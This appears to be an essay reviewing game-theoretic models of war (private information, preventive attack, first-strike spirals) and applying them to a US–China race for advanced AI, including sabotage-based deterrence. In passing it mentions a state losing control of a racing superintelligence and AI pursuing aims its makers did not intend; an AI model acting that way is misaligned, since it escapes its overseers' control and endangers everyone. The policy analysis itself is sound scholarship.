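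The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued that wars usually begin when two nations disagree about their relative strength. Such disagreement could make a deal impossible. For example, if each side would lose the equivalent of a tenth of the prize by fighting, and each thinks it has more than a 60% chance of winning, each will insist on more than half the prize.

Fearon considers three reasons for such a disagreement. Leaders may be carried away by emotion, analysts may read the same complicated evidence differently, or one side may have private information. Only the last is consistent with full rationality, because two fully rational governments with the same information should reach the same estimate.

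Real governments are not perfectly rational, so shared uncertainty about a new technology could still leave both sides overconfident. Exchanging secrets would not help in that case, because the overconfidence would come from their limited ability to interpret the evidence.

Even with private information, two rational states seem unlikely to both stay optimistic about winning. If state A sees that state B is ready to fight, A should suspect that B has private evidence of its own strength, and B should suspect the same of A. Mark Fey and Kristopher Ramsay argued in *Mutual Optimism and War* (2007) that this reasoning leads both sides to a peaceful settlement.

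Slantchev and Tarar reply that Fey and Ramsay's models let one side impose peace on an opponent that would rather fight. They illustrate this by adding a "hotline" to a version of the one-offer model, so that A can always reopen talks after B chooses war. War then never happens, but A never concedes anything, so B must forever accept terms it likes less than fighting, whereas in a real crisis it could attack. They point out that in the ordinary one-offer model, war occurs exactly when A is confident enough to make the low offer and B is strong, which they count as optimism on both sides.

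Fey and Ramsay (2011) object in *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight* that A is optimistic in this model only about whether B will accept its offer. They argue that one optimistic side is enough to create a risk of war, so the outbreak of war doesn't show that both sides were optimistic. In one of their examples, war can break out even though neither side is optimistic, because each takes the other's restraint as a sign of weakness.

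Debs (2020), in *Mutual Optimism and War, and the Strategic Tensions of the July Crisis*, suggests another way both sides can stay optimistic. A state may attack because it cares intensely about the issue, even if it expects to lose, so its willingness to fight is weak evidence of its strength. When Russia mobilised in 1914, both its French allies and German enemies celebrated. Debs argues that Russian leaders were not confident of victory but were determined enough to fight anyway.

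The dispute is partly about what counts as optimism. In all of these models at least one side knows something the other doesn't, so none of them shows that shared uncertainty leads rational states to war.

### Which crises become wars

If hidden strength decides whether a crisis ends in war, outsiders will struggle to predict the outcome. Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, argues that anything both states can observe, such as the size of their armies, affects the terms of a deal and so can't explain why they failed to reach one. Analysts may be able to tell which pairs of states could fight, but Gartzke considers it effectively random which of two similar crises leads to war.

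Gartzke thinks that participants, like analysts, can't foresee war. In the example with d at 0.2, A doesn't know whether its low offer will start a war, and an analyst who knows only what A knows can't predict it either. Here private information causes both the war and the analyst's surprise. A series of unpredicted wars would therefore be weak evidence that unpredictability causes war.

Gartzke's original proof put the chance of war in such crises at 50%. Coletta and Gartzke (2003), in *Testing War in the Error Term*, corrected it because A also faces war costs and so demands less than the proof had assumed. In the corrected example, the two sides are equally strong, the prize is worth 100 and war would cost A 20. A knows only that war would cost B between zero and some maximum, with every value equally likely. The chance of war is zero if that maximum is 20, 10% if it is 25 and 25% if it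 is 40.

So the risk grows gradually with the range of costs A has to consider, whereas in the earlier example it jumps from zero to 50% at the threshold. A higher ceiling also raises B's average cost, so the example doesn't isolate the effect of the range. But it shows that war can come from private information about willingness to fight, even when both sides agree on who is stronger. Researchers can seldom measure these costs, which makes the model hard to test statistically.

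### AI as hidden strength

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) write in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI, unlike planes or missiles, "escapes easy counting", and that current assessments of its capabilities are imprecise and often wrong. In the model, A bases its middle estimate of B's strength on the visible computing power of B's data centres, and the algorithms that outsiders can't see add to d.

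Faster technological change would probably increase the amount and value of private information. When weapons improve slowly, a secret lead is usually small, and rivals have years to learn about it from exercises and exports. If AI compresses decades of research into a few years, a rival's knowledge goes out of date sooner, and a secret lead of one year may give a much larger military advantage.

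AI capabilities can also be hard to demonstrate without losing them. A missile test shows the missile's range without making the remaining missiles less useful, but a state that proves it can break into a rival's network shows the rival what to repair. Anthropic and OpenAI faced a version of this problem with their cryptography announcement. A government with a similar secret could not make a threat specific enough to be believed without giving away its advantage. A strong B therefore can't easily show that it isn't weak.

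AI may also make bluffing easier. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) warns of a "fog of war machine", AI that generates elaborate deceptions to hide a state's true intentions or capabilities. If weak states can fake signs of strength, their rivals have less reason to believe such signs even when they are real.

Rendall and colleagues also describe a clear case of private information, in which a state enters a confrontation without knowing that secret cyberattacks have already compromised its systems. They add that different parties will probably reach different conclusions about how AI affects the balance of power. That could happen even if everyone had the same evidence, and the danger would then come from shared uncertainty and imperfect reasoning.

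The cost of war determines whether these secrets are large enough to matter. If fighting costs each side half the value of the prize, the threshold for d is 0.5. Since d can't exceed 0.5, the low offer is never worth making. A full nuclear war between the United States and China would surely cost at least that much. Private information about AI is therefore more likely to cause a limited conflict, such as a blockade or a campaign of sabotage, whose expected costs are low at the start.

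The nuclear case would change if one side secretly believed that AI could protect it from retaliation, because it would then expect to suffer much less in a war. Rendall and colleagues report worries that AI could find submarines and mobile missile launchers, or enable missile defences to stop every warhead. They also cite Fearon's more recent view that countermeasures could defeat such efforts, and that even AI far beyond human ability would struggle to overcome them. But a government can still act on a false belief that it is safe, and secrecy makes that belief harder for outsiders to correct.

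### Spies, leaks and the spread of technology

One reply is that secrets about AI won't last. Rendall and colleagues note that some analysts expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) considers it unlikely that a state could keep a superintelligence project secret. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists spies, leaks and whistleblowers as ways to learn how capable a secret AI project is. It rates cyber espionage for this purpose as moderately feasible, within one to three years. But it warns that systems used only inside an organisation are harder to monitor than those available to outsiders.

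Perfect intelligence would remove the danger in the one-offer example, because A would always know what to offer. Imperfect intelligence can lower or raise the chance of war. Suppose war costs each side 0.1 and A's spies are right 80% of the time. If d is 0.2, A makes the safe offer when its spies report that B is strong. War then happens only when they mistake a strong B for a weak one, so its overall chance falls from 50% to 10%. If d is 0.05, A would make the safe offer even without spies. With them, it makes the low offer when they report that B is weak, and the chance of war rises from zero to 10%.

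Even perfect intelligence can be dangerous if only one side has it and the terms of peace are fixed. *Reasoning about War with Uncertainty about Victory* (Fey and Ramsay 2019) studies crises in which either side can attack and peace means an even split. In one example, each state is equally likely to be able to attack with a new weapon, only defend against it, or do neither. A state that can attack with the weapon wins 90% of the time against one that can do neither and 30% of the time against one that can only defend. All other contests are even, and the losses from fighting are small.

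At first, only states with the weapon start wars. A state with the defence stays at peace, because its rival's restraint shows that the rival lacks the weapon, and an even fight isn't worth starting. Once the rival gets perfect intelligence, it no longer attacks a state it knows has the defence, even when it has the weapon, so its restraint no longer reveals whether it does. The defended state now attacks, because it may be facing an opponent it would beat 70% of the time. War breaks out in seven of the nine possible pairings, up from five.

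The two examples differ mainly in whether a government can use what it learns to change its offer. Espionage may therefore prevent a war during long negotiations over chips or territory, but could start one in a deadlocked crisis.

The fast spread of AI could also make secret military advantages smaller. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) considers it almost certain that smaller wars speed up the development and spread of military AI, and describes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea as already learning from each other. If rivals soon have similar systems, a secret lead can't change the odds of victory by much, and d stays small. The paper considers a resulting rise in the risk of great-power war plausible but possibly modest.

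Similar equipment doesn't guarantee similar strength. Two states may fly the same drones while only one has software that can coordinate thousands of them. If AI speeds up weapons research enough, even a lead of a few months could be worth hiding.

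## Preventive attack on a rival expected to pull ahead

Fearon's second explanation for war is the commitment problem. Even if neither state has secrets, one may attack because it can't rely on its rival to keep today's bargain once the rival is stronger.

Suppose states A and B dispute a territory that will yield an income of 1 a year for ten years. A war would cost each of them 1, and the winner would take all the income. State A has an 80% chance of winning today, so it expects 7 from fighting and B expects 1. In a year, B will have new weapons, and A's chance of winning will fall to 30%. Both sides know all of this.

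If A took three-quarters of the income every year, it would get 7.5 and B would get 2.5, and both would do better than by fighting. But B would not keep to this deal once its weapons arrived. Nine years of income would then remain, of which the deal would give B 2.25, while B could expect 5.3 from a war. B would therefore insist on at least 5.3, leaving A at most 3.7. Even if B handed over all of the first year's income, A would get at most 4.7 from peace, so it attacks.

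Fearon stressed that a declining state fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger. This can give it a reason to attack now even if it doesn't fear that the rival will attack later.

The speed of the change matters as well as its size. If A's chance of winning fell by only two percentage points a year, fighting in the second year would still be worth 6.02 to A. B could then keep the peace by handing over the first year's income, which would bring A's total to 7.02. Powell's 2006 work treats large, rapid shifts in power as a general cause of bargaining failure, because the rising side can't compensate the declining side quickly enough for what it is about to lose. Better forecasts would not help A and B, since they already forecast the shift perfectly.

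### Attacking now or waiting to learn more

Real governments can't be sure that a rival will pull ahead. Suppose a government would lose 100 if a rival gained a decisive advantage in AI, and 25 if it launched an attack certain to prevent that. The chance that the rival gains this advantage is either 10% or 50%, and the government thinks the two are equally likely. The average chance is 30%, so the government expects to lose 30 if it does nothing, and attacking looks better because it would lose only 25.

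If the government can learn the true chance in time, however, it should wait. It would hold back at 10%, with an expected loss of 10, and attack at 50%, with a loss of 25, so its average loss from waiting is 17.5. If the opportunity to attack disappears before the government learns anything, the average loss from waiting is 30 and attacking is better.

| Possible chances of the rival's advantage | Does the government learn the chance in time? | Does the attack always work? | Cost of attacking now | Cost of waiting |
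|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% or 50% | No | Yes | 25 | 30 |
| 10% or 50% | Yes | Yes | 25 | 17.5 |
| 0% or 60% | No | Yes | 25 | 30 |
| 0% or 60% | Yes | Yes | 25 | 12.5 |
| 10% or 50% | No | Half the time | 40 | 30 |

Widening the range to 0% or 60% leaves the average at 30%. If the government can't learn more, the wider range doesn't change its decision, even if it strongly dislikes risk, because it faces a 30% chance of losing 100 in both cases. If it can learn more, the wider range lowers the expected loss from waiting. An attack that works only half the time leaves half the expected loss, which brings the total expected loss from attacking to 40, so the government should not launch it.

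Opportunities to attack often shrink gradually. For example, the rival might disperse its data centres, making a later attack less likely to succeed. In the 10%-or-50% example, waiting to learn is still better as long as a later attack has more than a 70% chance of succeeding. A government that thinks it might not learn the answer in time should wait if it has at least a 40% chance of learning it by then.

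Unpredictability can make an attack more tempting if a government plans for the worst case instead of the average. Suppose it can't learn more and its attack would work half the time. With a range of 10% to 50%, the worst-case loss is 50 whether it attacks or waits. With a range of 0% to 60%, the worst-case loss is 55 if it attacks and 60 if it waits, so it attacks, although waiting still has the lower average loss.

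Planners who reason this way should also consider the worst outcome their own attack could cause. If the attack carries a 1% chance of a wider war with a loss of 1,000, that adds 10 to its average loss. Even an attack certain to stop the rival would then have an average loss of 35, compared with 30 for doing nothing. A worst-case planner would focus on the 1,000. The wider spread therefore encourages an attack mainly when leaders are pessimistic about the rival's progress but optimistic about escalation.

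### Not knowing when the rival will succeed

Earlier models of shifting power assumed that both sides foresaw the shift exactly. *Arms Diffusion and War* (Bas and Coe, 2012) lets the shift happen at random. In its basic case, A has a new weapon and B doesn't, but each year B has some chance of acquiring it. Until it does, B can offer A everything in dispute, but it can't promise not to use its new strength afterwards.

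A attacks if

p₁ − c_A + kλ(p₁ − p₂) > 1 + kλ(c_A + c_B).

Here p₁ is A's chance of winning a war while it alone has the weapon, and p₂ is its chance once both have it. The yearly costs of war to A and B are c_A and c_B, as shares of the prize, and λ is B's chance of getting the weapon in the next year. k measures how much the states value future income. If each values next year's income at 90% of this year's, k is 9.

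Suppose A's chance of winning would fall from 90% to 50% once B got the weapon, and war costs each side 0.1 a year. A then attacks if B's yearly chance of getting the weapon is above about 11%. If A's chance of winning would fall only to 60%, the threshold doubles to about 22%. If the fall is no larger than the two sides' combined costs, here 20 percentage points, A doesn't attack even if B is certain to get the weapon next year.

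Bas and Coe argue that A could not keep up by building more of its existing weapons, because no number of them would make up for lacking a technology important enough to cause a war.

Uncertainty about when B will succeed can prevent a war. Suppose B's programme takes ten years on average. If A can't observe B's progress and gives it a 10% chance of success each year, that is below the 11% threshold, so A never attacks. If A can watch B's progress, it knows when success is a year away. The chance of success in the coming year is then 100%, and A attacks.

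By keeping this peace, A risks its rival succeeding sooner than expected. Bas and Coe suggest that the United States didn't use force to protect its nuclear monopoly partly because it expected the Soviet Union to take much longer to build a bomb. The Soviet test in 1949 came before American leaders felt any urgent need to act. Their model also explains why states sometimes attack a rival that would never have succeeded.

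The effect reverses if the hidden programme looks more likely to succeed. If the programme has a 12% chance of success each year and A can't observe its progress, A attacks at once. If A could observe progress, it might wait for years, and might never attack if the programme failed. Good intelligence can therefore delay an attack and help a state avoid a mistaken one, but it also lets the state see when it has little time left to act.

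Bas and Coe also study a race in which neither state has the weapon yet. Suppose A and B are evenly matched, and whichever gets the weapon first would win a war 90% of the time. If each has a 20% chance of getting it next year, the expected shift in power is zero, even though either could end up far ahead. If A's chance is 10% and B's is 30%, A's probability of winning a war falls by eight percentage points on average. This imbalance makes war more likely, and so does the fear that whoever gets the weapon first will attack. Bas and Coe argue that war at this stage becomes less likely when states can't foresee which technology will come next.

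### Attacking a programme that may not exist

Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, consider a state, B, that chooses whether to build up its strength, and a rival, A, that can attack to prevent it. If A can see what B is doing, the threat of preventive war may deter B from building up, and there is peace. If A can't see, B may hope to finish before A notices, so A may attack without firm evidence that B is building up.

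The earlier numbers show how this can lead to mistaken wars. A would lose 25 by launching a fully effective attack and 100 if B gained its advantage, so attacking makes sense only if the chance that B is building is at least 25%. If A were sure that B would build, it would attack, so B would do better not to build. But if A were sure that B would never build, it would never attack, and B could build safely.

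In the stable outcome, B builds a quarter of the time, and A attacks often enough to make building no better for B than restraint. Three out of four attacks therefore hit B when it is building nothing. If A lost only 10 by attacking, B would build a tenth of the time, and nine out of ten attacks would be mistakes. Debs and Monteiro similarly conclude that the more effective preventive wars are, the more likely they are to hit states that were not arming. They apply their theory to the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

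In this model, A's uncertainty about what B is doing is an essential cause of war. The danger arises because B could shift the balance of power and only B knows whether it is trying to. If neither side could influence or observe an approaching shift, B would have no secret programme for A to suspect.

The argument applies most directly to a secret military AI project, or one hidden inside a commercial laboratory. American and Chinese companies openly develop advanced AI, so each government knows the other country has programmes but may not know how close they are to a breakthrough. This situation is closer to Bas and Coe's nuclear cases, in which the main uncertainty was about progress.

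### Would AI cause a large enough shift?

Much of the research on preventive attacks over AI comes from RAND, an American policy research organisation. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) used three scenarios to study how pressure for preventive action could turn into war. They judged the probability of war to be low in absolute terms, and thought a state was more likely to start a war to preserve its monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one.

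Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, quotes the RAND researchers' four main variables in his newsletter (Clark 2025, *Import AI 430*). These are the nature of the expected power shift, the effectiveness of preventive strategies, their costs, and how inevitable leaders think conflict with the rival is. The last one matters because losing a lead to a friendly state might do little harm. The spread of possible outcomes is not one of the four, so unpredictability can increase the risk in this framework only by changing what leaders believe about them.

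The RAND researchers expect the danger to be greatest when leaders think AGI will make an economy grow explosively and give its owner a decisive military lead, especially if they also think the change will be fast and the benefit of being first will last. Clark concludes that much depends on whether leaders believe in powerful AI at all. Together these beliefs amount to a fairly definite forecast, so a leader who is unsure about each of them may see less reason to risk a war.

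Protecting a monopoly on AGI is more dangerous than preventing one. Leaders of a state that already has AGI have seen what it can do, so they may be more confident about what they would lose if a rival caught up. AGI may also give them a better way to attack. Either effect could outweigh the greater safety they should feel from being ahead.

Bas and Coe's historical examples include both preventive attack and restraint. They interpret the early part of New Zealand's Musket Wars as preventive, with Maori tribes that had guns trying to destroy or enslave tribes that might soon obtain them. Muskets were cheap, and once a European ship had landed, nobody could stop the nearest tribe from buying them. The United States held a nuclear monopoly for four years without attacking the Soviet Union, and its leaders thought they had more time before the Soviets had a bomb.

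A revised version of the RAND paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, applies the finding about monopoly to preventive attacks instead of preventive war. The change is useful because a state might sabotage a rival's training run without intending to start a war.

### Deterrence through sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose using the threat of such attacks to discourage a race for dominance. In the system they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a state that tries to gain unilateral control through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. The name refers to mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side can attack without suffering a devastating response.

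Methods of sabotage range from covert interference with training to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* explains why rivals would want to use them. A state racing towards superintelligence might lose control of its system and endanger everyone. If it kept control, it could threaten the survival of its rivals. Rivals therefore have a motive for sabotage even when they cannot predict which will happen, as long as both outcomes look bad enough.

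Michael Mazarr, a RAND researcher, argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. He also argues that intelligence about a rival's progress is unlikely to be reliable enough to justify starting a war, and that there is no obvious point at which to attack. A state might also reach superintelligence before its rival acted and then use it to block the attack. In the earlier example, these problems would make an attack less likely to work and increase the attacker's losses.

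The lack of a clear threshold also creates unpredictability. Mazarr warns that each side would watch the other with near paranoia, and that misperceptions could lead to a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". If a rival were close to a decisive advantage in 5% of years, and a warning system were right 90% of the time whether or not the danger was real, only about a third of its alarms would be genuine.

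If an attack would certainly prevent a loss of 100 but cause a loss of 25, a government should not act on the original 5% chance of the larger loss. Once an alarm raises that chance to 32%, attacking looks worthwhile, although about two in three such attacks would be mistakes. If the attack worked only half the time, the government should hold back even after an alarm. The danger therefore arises when a government has enough information to be alarmed but too little to be confident, and has an effective way to strike.

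In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answer critics of the proposal by arguing that, even without it, capable states would probably threaten a project that endangered their survival, and that suitable measures could make this situation more stable. Clearer rules about what each side will tolerate might prevent some attacks in the example above. But a clear rule also shows a rival how far it can go, and governments would have to agree on signs of AI progress that they can observe.

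Sabotage could also fail to deter if China doesn't expect an American advantage to be decisive. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, an analysis from the AI policy institute IAPS, breaks the case for deterrence into three premises and gives about a 70% chance to the first, that China would fear such an advantage. According to the analysis, Chinese awareness of AI is likely to grow, but officials may still find futuristic claims about decisive advantages hard to accept. If each of the other premises also had a 70% chance given the ones before it, the argument would have about a one-in-three chance of holding.

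### When sabotage is cheap

Objections to a large military attack may not apply to a small cyber operation. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Karl Mueller points out that an attacker may have little reason to hold back if it would lose almost nothing by trying, even when the operation will probably fail. In the example with an expected loss of 30, a cyberattack with a 5% chance of preventing that loss saves 1.5 on average, so it is worth trying if carrying it out means losing only 1. An attack that works half the time saves 15 on average, which does not justify losing 25 to carry it out.

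Mueller lists other possible methods, including assassinations, threats against researchers or investors, and manipulation of AI models. The threat of retaliation may not deter an attacker that expects to remain anonymous. But small, deniable operations usually do less damage, and a rival may recover quickly. A victim that identifies the attacker might also respond with force, a risk the earlier example leaves out.

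Some attacks on AI infrastructure will have little to do with fear of AGI. Data centres are useful targets in ordinary wars. In March 2026, for example, Iran bombed Amazon facilities in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Such attacks show that AI infrastructure is vulnerable, but they are poor evidence that states go to war because they expect a rival to pull ahead in AI.

A weaker state might also choose espionage over sabotage. Mueller suggests that China could let American companies do the expensive early work, then copy the results and try to apply them better. Destroying American laboratories would undermine that strategy. Copying becomes less attractive, however, if China expects the United States to gain a lasting advantage before China can catch up.

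### What leaders believe about the shift

Mueller argues that leaders' beliefs about AGI affect stability more than the technology's actual progress or effects. A state could attack because it wrongly believes a rival is about to gain a decisive advantage, or fail to act because it doesn't notice a real one. Even if Fearon is right that AGI can't protect a state from nuclear retaliation, a leader who believes otherwise may still act on that belief.

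A government may attack because it overestimates a coming power shift, while feeling quite sure of its forecast. In the example with losses of 100 and 25, a government convinced that its rival has an 80% chance of gaining a decisive advantage expects to lose 80 by waiting and 25 by attacking. It will therefore attack, even if the true chance is 5%. Considering a wider range of possibilities might make it more cautious.

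AI companies have an incentive to encourage this kind of mistake. Mueller advises the leading state to avoid exaggerating AGI's military and coercive potential when its rival feels insecure. But dramatic claims help companies raise money, and companies have more influence over public expectations than the US government does. A promise of overwhelming advantages, made to attract investors, might also persuade a foreign government that falling behind is too dangerous.

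In the same collection, Sarah Kreps instead thinks the main danger is a long period before AGI arrives, when states are unsure about each other's capabilities and intentions and may miscalculate. A faster and more transparent race could therefore be safer. But Miles Brundage argues in his chapter that the speed of competition leads companies and countries to neglect safety and security.

Kreps makes one of the strongest arguments that unpredictability is dangerous, but her argument depends on what causes the uncertainty. Greater transparency might prevent a mistaken attack if one side is hiding its capabilities. But if neither side knows when AGI will arrive, a faster race could force the losing side to act sooner. In the earlier comparison of two ten-year programmes, greater visibility triggers an attack that uncertainty would have prevented.

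Mueller doubts that less predictable events would be a severe problem, because leaders usually avoid knowingly taking large risks when they go to war. But he also cites Japan in 1941 as starting a disastrous war out of strategic desperation. Unpredictability is more likely to restrain leaders who think they can live with the status quo than those who expect to lose everything by waiting.

RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* says that uncertainty about AGI might increase pressure for preventive action, but that leaders might also avoid great risks when they don't know how large or close the danger is. The abstract doesn't indicate which effect is stronger. Judging from the arithmetic, that seems to depend on what leaders think they will lose, whether an attack would work, and whether they can learn more before it is too late.

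In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise, participants heard that China had started a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months, and then that an American company claimed to have passed an important threshold and wanted government support. They stressed that the US government needed to understand AI developments at home and abroad. A government should want this information if it still has time to act on it, though one exercise can't show how leaders would behave if the threat were real.

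### Racing without secrets, and riding out a rival's lead

States may also race towards a power shift when they have the same information. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose between a baseline pace and a faster one with less attention to risk. The model assumes that exactly one will develop AGI first and that neither knows the other's decision when it chooses, but both agree about the benefits of winning and the dangers of going faster.

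When the first-mover advantage exceeds the expected risks, both rivals have an incentive to accelerate. They may do so even when the risks are larger, although cooperation is then easier to sustain. In the model, the winner is uncertain, but neither side has private information about the stakes. A large expected prize is enough to create the race. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, adds shared dangers such as misuse and misalignment (AI pursuing aims its makers did not intend) and finds that these could create conditions for cooperation.

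Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small advances, with uneven effects across the economy and military. If so, perhaps no single advance will be large enough to justify an attack. In the ten-year territory example, B could compensate A for a slow shift but not for a sudden one. Mazarr therefore favours mutual restraint and resilience over threats of sabotage. The weakness of this approach is that AI may progress faster than Mazarr expects, or leaders may believe that it will.

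*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes preparing for several possible courses of AI development. The United States would make its AI industry harder to disable and develop ways to counter a rival's new military capabilities. The strategy doesn't aim to win the AI race or slow it down.

Such preparation could reduce the pressure on both sides to attack. If American AI companies spread their work over more data centres, a rival's attack would be less likely to succeed. If the United States could limit its loss from a rival's AI lead, it would have less reason to strike first. In the earlier example, reducing this loss from 100 to 80 lowers the expected loss from waiting to 24, just below the loss of 25 from attacking.

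A government can make these preparations without knowing exactly when AGI will arrive, but it has to pay for them in advance. Private companies may resist spending money on spare capacity they hope never to use. Some countermeasures could also alarm a rival. Spare data centres pose little threat, but a defence that protects a country from retaliation could make its neighbours fear that it will attack.

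## Striking first in a crisis

A government can also attack because it thinks its rival will do so within days or hours. The rival may have the same fear, so two states that both prefer peace could go to war because neither wants to be attacked first. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, the economist Schelling (1958) asked whether such mutual fear could lead rational people to fight. *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980) includes the example of a householder with a gun who finds an armed burglar downstairs. Both would rather the burglar left quietly, but either may shoot for fear that the other will shoot first.

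### A game of striking or waiting

Suppose two states in a crisis each decide whether to strike or wait, without seeing the other's decision. The table gives the value of each outcome to one of them.

| | Rival waits | Rival strikes |
|---|---|---|
| State waits | 0 | −10 |
| State strikes | −2 | −6 |

Peace is the best outcome for both states. A state loses 2 if it attacks a rival that was going to wait, so striking makes sense only as protection. If the rival attacks, a state that also strikes loses 6 instead of 10.

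If the rival strikes with probability p, waiting is worth −10p on average and striking is worth −2(1 − p) − 6p, or −2 − 4p. Striking is better once p exceeds one third. If better-protected forces reduce the loss from a rival's first strike to 7, waiting is worth −7p, and striking is better only once p exceeds two thirds.

Each state also has to consider the other's threshold. Suppose state A has well-protected forces and a threshold of two thirds, while state B has exposed forces and a threshold of one third. After an ambiguous military exercise, both know that B puts the chance of an attack by A at 40%, which is enough for B to strike. A had no intention of attacking, but it can work out what B will do, so it strikes too, even though its own forces are well protected. If both thresholds had been two thirds, the exercise would not have led either state to strike, and both would have known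 that.

A state can therefore gain by making its rival safer. Schelling suggested that a state might benefit from improving an enemy's warning system at its own expense, or from limiting its own capacity for surprise in a way the enemy can see.

### When fear feeds on fear

Schelling began with two sides that each have a known chance of attacking when they shouldn't, through error or irrationality. Each side's worry about the other's worry adds nothing to the risk of war until these chances reach a threshold, where it makes war certain. In the game above, if each state has a 10% chance of attacking by mistake, neither has a reason to strike deliberately, and war happens 19% of the time. If one state's chance rises to 30%, war by mistake becomes more likely, but neither state has a reason to strike deliberately. At 35%, its rival strikes in self-defence, the first state foresees this, and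 both attack.

The uncertainty here is shared because both sides know the same odds. The risk of military AI malfunctioning would work the same way if both governments understood it equally well. It would lead to a deliberate strike only if the odds were bad enough to justify one without any spiral of suspicion.

Schelling found that fear builds up gradually if people shoot out of nervousness rather than calculation. Suppose each side's chance of attacking is 10% plus half of the other side's chance. Both chances then settle at 20%. If each side instead adds four fifths of the other's chance to the 10%, both settle at 50%, and even a calm leader would have reason to strike.

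A calculating government can produce the same effect through its warning system. Operators who demand less evidence before reporting an attack will miss fewer real attacks but raise more false alarms. When one state makes its system more sensitive, it becomes more likely to retaliate against an attack that never happened, which can give the other state a reason to make its own system more sensitive. Both might be safer if they agreed to make their systems less sensitive, but neither could easily check that the other was complying, because sensitivity depends partly on how officers will interpret the evidence at the time.

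These spirals need something to start them. Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, thinks there is strong historical evidence that wars do not start by accident. If the starting chance is 1% instead of 10%, even the stronger spiral of nervousness stops at 5%.

### Small private doubts

Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2008), in *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk*, drop the assumption that both sides see the same odds. In their model, each state makes its own estimate of how much continued peace is worth and cannot see the other's estimate. Peace can collapse even when both estimates are very accurate.

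The strike-or-wait game shows why. We have so far assumed that peace is worth 0 to both sides. If each state must instead estimate its value, a state whose estimate is below −2 will strike even if it is sure its rival will wait. A state whose estimate is just above −2 faces a roughly even chance of attack, because its rival's estimate is about as likely to be lower as higher. That chance exceeds its threshold for striking, so it strikes too. A state with a slightly higher estimate must then worry that a rival with that estimate will strike, and the same reasoning applies to successively higher estimates until an even chance of attack no longer justifies striking.

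If a side faces an even chance of attack, striking first is worth −4. Waiting is worth v/2 − 5, where v is the value of peace and suffering a first strike is worth −10. Waiting is better only if v is above 2, so a side that values peace at 0 strikes. If suffering a first strike is worth −7 instead, waiting is better whenever v is above −1, so the same side waits.

| Loss from suffering a first strike | Chance of attack that justifies striking | Lowest value of peace that works if both see the same estimate | Lowest value that works if estimates are private |
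|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One third | −2 | 2 |
| 8 | One half | −2 | 0 |
| 7 | Two thirds | −2 | −1 |

Chassang and Padró i Miquel distinguish a predatory motive, the gain from attacking a peaceful rival, from a preemptive motive, the gain from striking when the rival strikes too. If both sides see the same estimate, only the predatory motive affects whether they can keep the peace. If their estimates are private, both motives affect it. In the game, a state loses 2 by attacking a peaceful rival but saves 4 by striking when the rival also strikes, so peace fails. Peace holds if the saving falls to 1.

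The estimates do damage because they are private, whatever the size of their errors. Two governments relying on the same public estimate could keep the peace even if it was very rough, as long as it put the value of peace above −2. More accurate intelligence would not help if each side kept it private.

Real governments probably do not follow such a long chain of reasoning. Schelling observed that a person can continue a series of "he thinks I think" only as far as time and stamina allow. Two leaders who each assume that the other wants peace, and reason no further, will keep the peace. But the result does show that a little mistrust is most dangerous in crises where a state has much more to lose by striking second than by striking needlessly.

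### Which weapons raise the danger

Jervis argued in 1978 that the security dilemma is most severe when offence has the advantage and states can't tell offensive arms from defensive ones. Offence has the advantage when attacking the other side's forces is easier than defending one's own. If states can't tell the arms apart, a neighbour preparing to defend itself looks just like one preparing to attack. If defence has the advantage and states can tell the difference, those that want only to be safe can arm without frightening anyone. Jervis treated secure nuclear retaliation as equivalent to an advantage for defence, because an attacker knows that its own country will be destroyed in turn.

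AI seems likely to make offensive and defensive arms harder to tell apart. Software that plans the supply of a defensive line can also plan the supply of an invasion. Vaynman and Volpe, also writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, point out that military and civilian uses of AI are often functionally identical. AI's effect on the balance between offence and defence is less clear. Fearon guesses in the same volume that AI would help defenders in conventional war, because attackers have to cross open ground while sensors and firepower improve. But he adds that if only one side could disable its rival's command systems while protecting its own, that side's attacks could become much stronger, at least for a while.

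Trager (2024) also challenges Jervis's view in *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, using a formal model and historical examples to argue that a greater offensive advantage can lead to better outcomes under some conditions.

In Chassang and Padró i Miquel's model, adding weapons can make war more likely even though it makes war worse for everyone. Suppose new weapons raise the losses in the game from 2, 6 and 10 to 3, 8 and 14. If both states see the same estimate, peace becomes easier to keep, because attacking a peaceful rival now loses 3 instead of 2. With private estimates, however, peace must be worth at least 3 instead of 2, because the new weapons add most to the losses of a state that waits too long. Nuclear arsenals large enough to ruin both countries whoever fires first make war less likely. The 2010 version of the paper also finds that more weapons can either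 help or harm cooperation.

Unequal strength can calm a crisis too. A much stronger state has little to fear from a surprise attack, and a much weaker one gains little by launching one. But the weaker side must keep enough weapons to deter an unprovoked attack. A large lead in military AI could therefore reduce the fear of surprise attack while increasing the temptation to use the lead.

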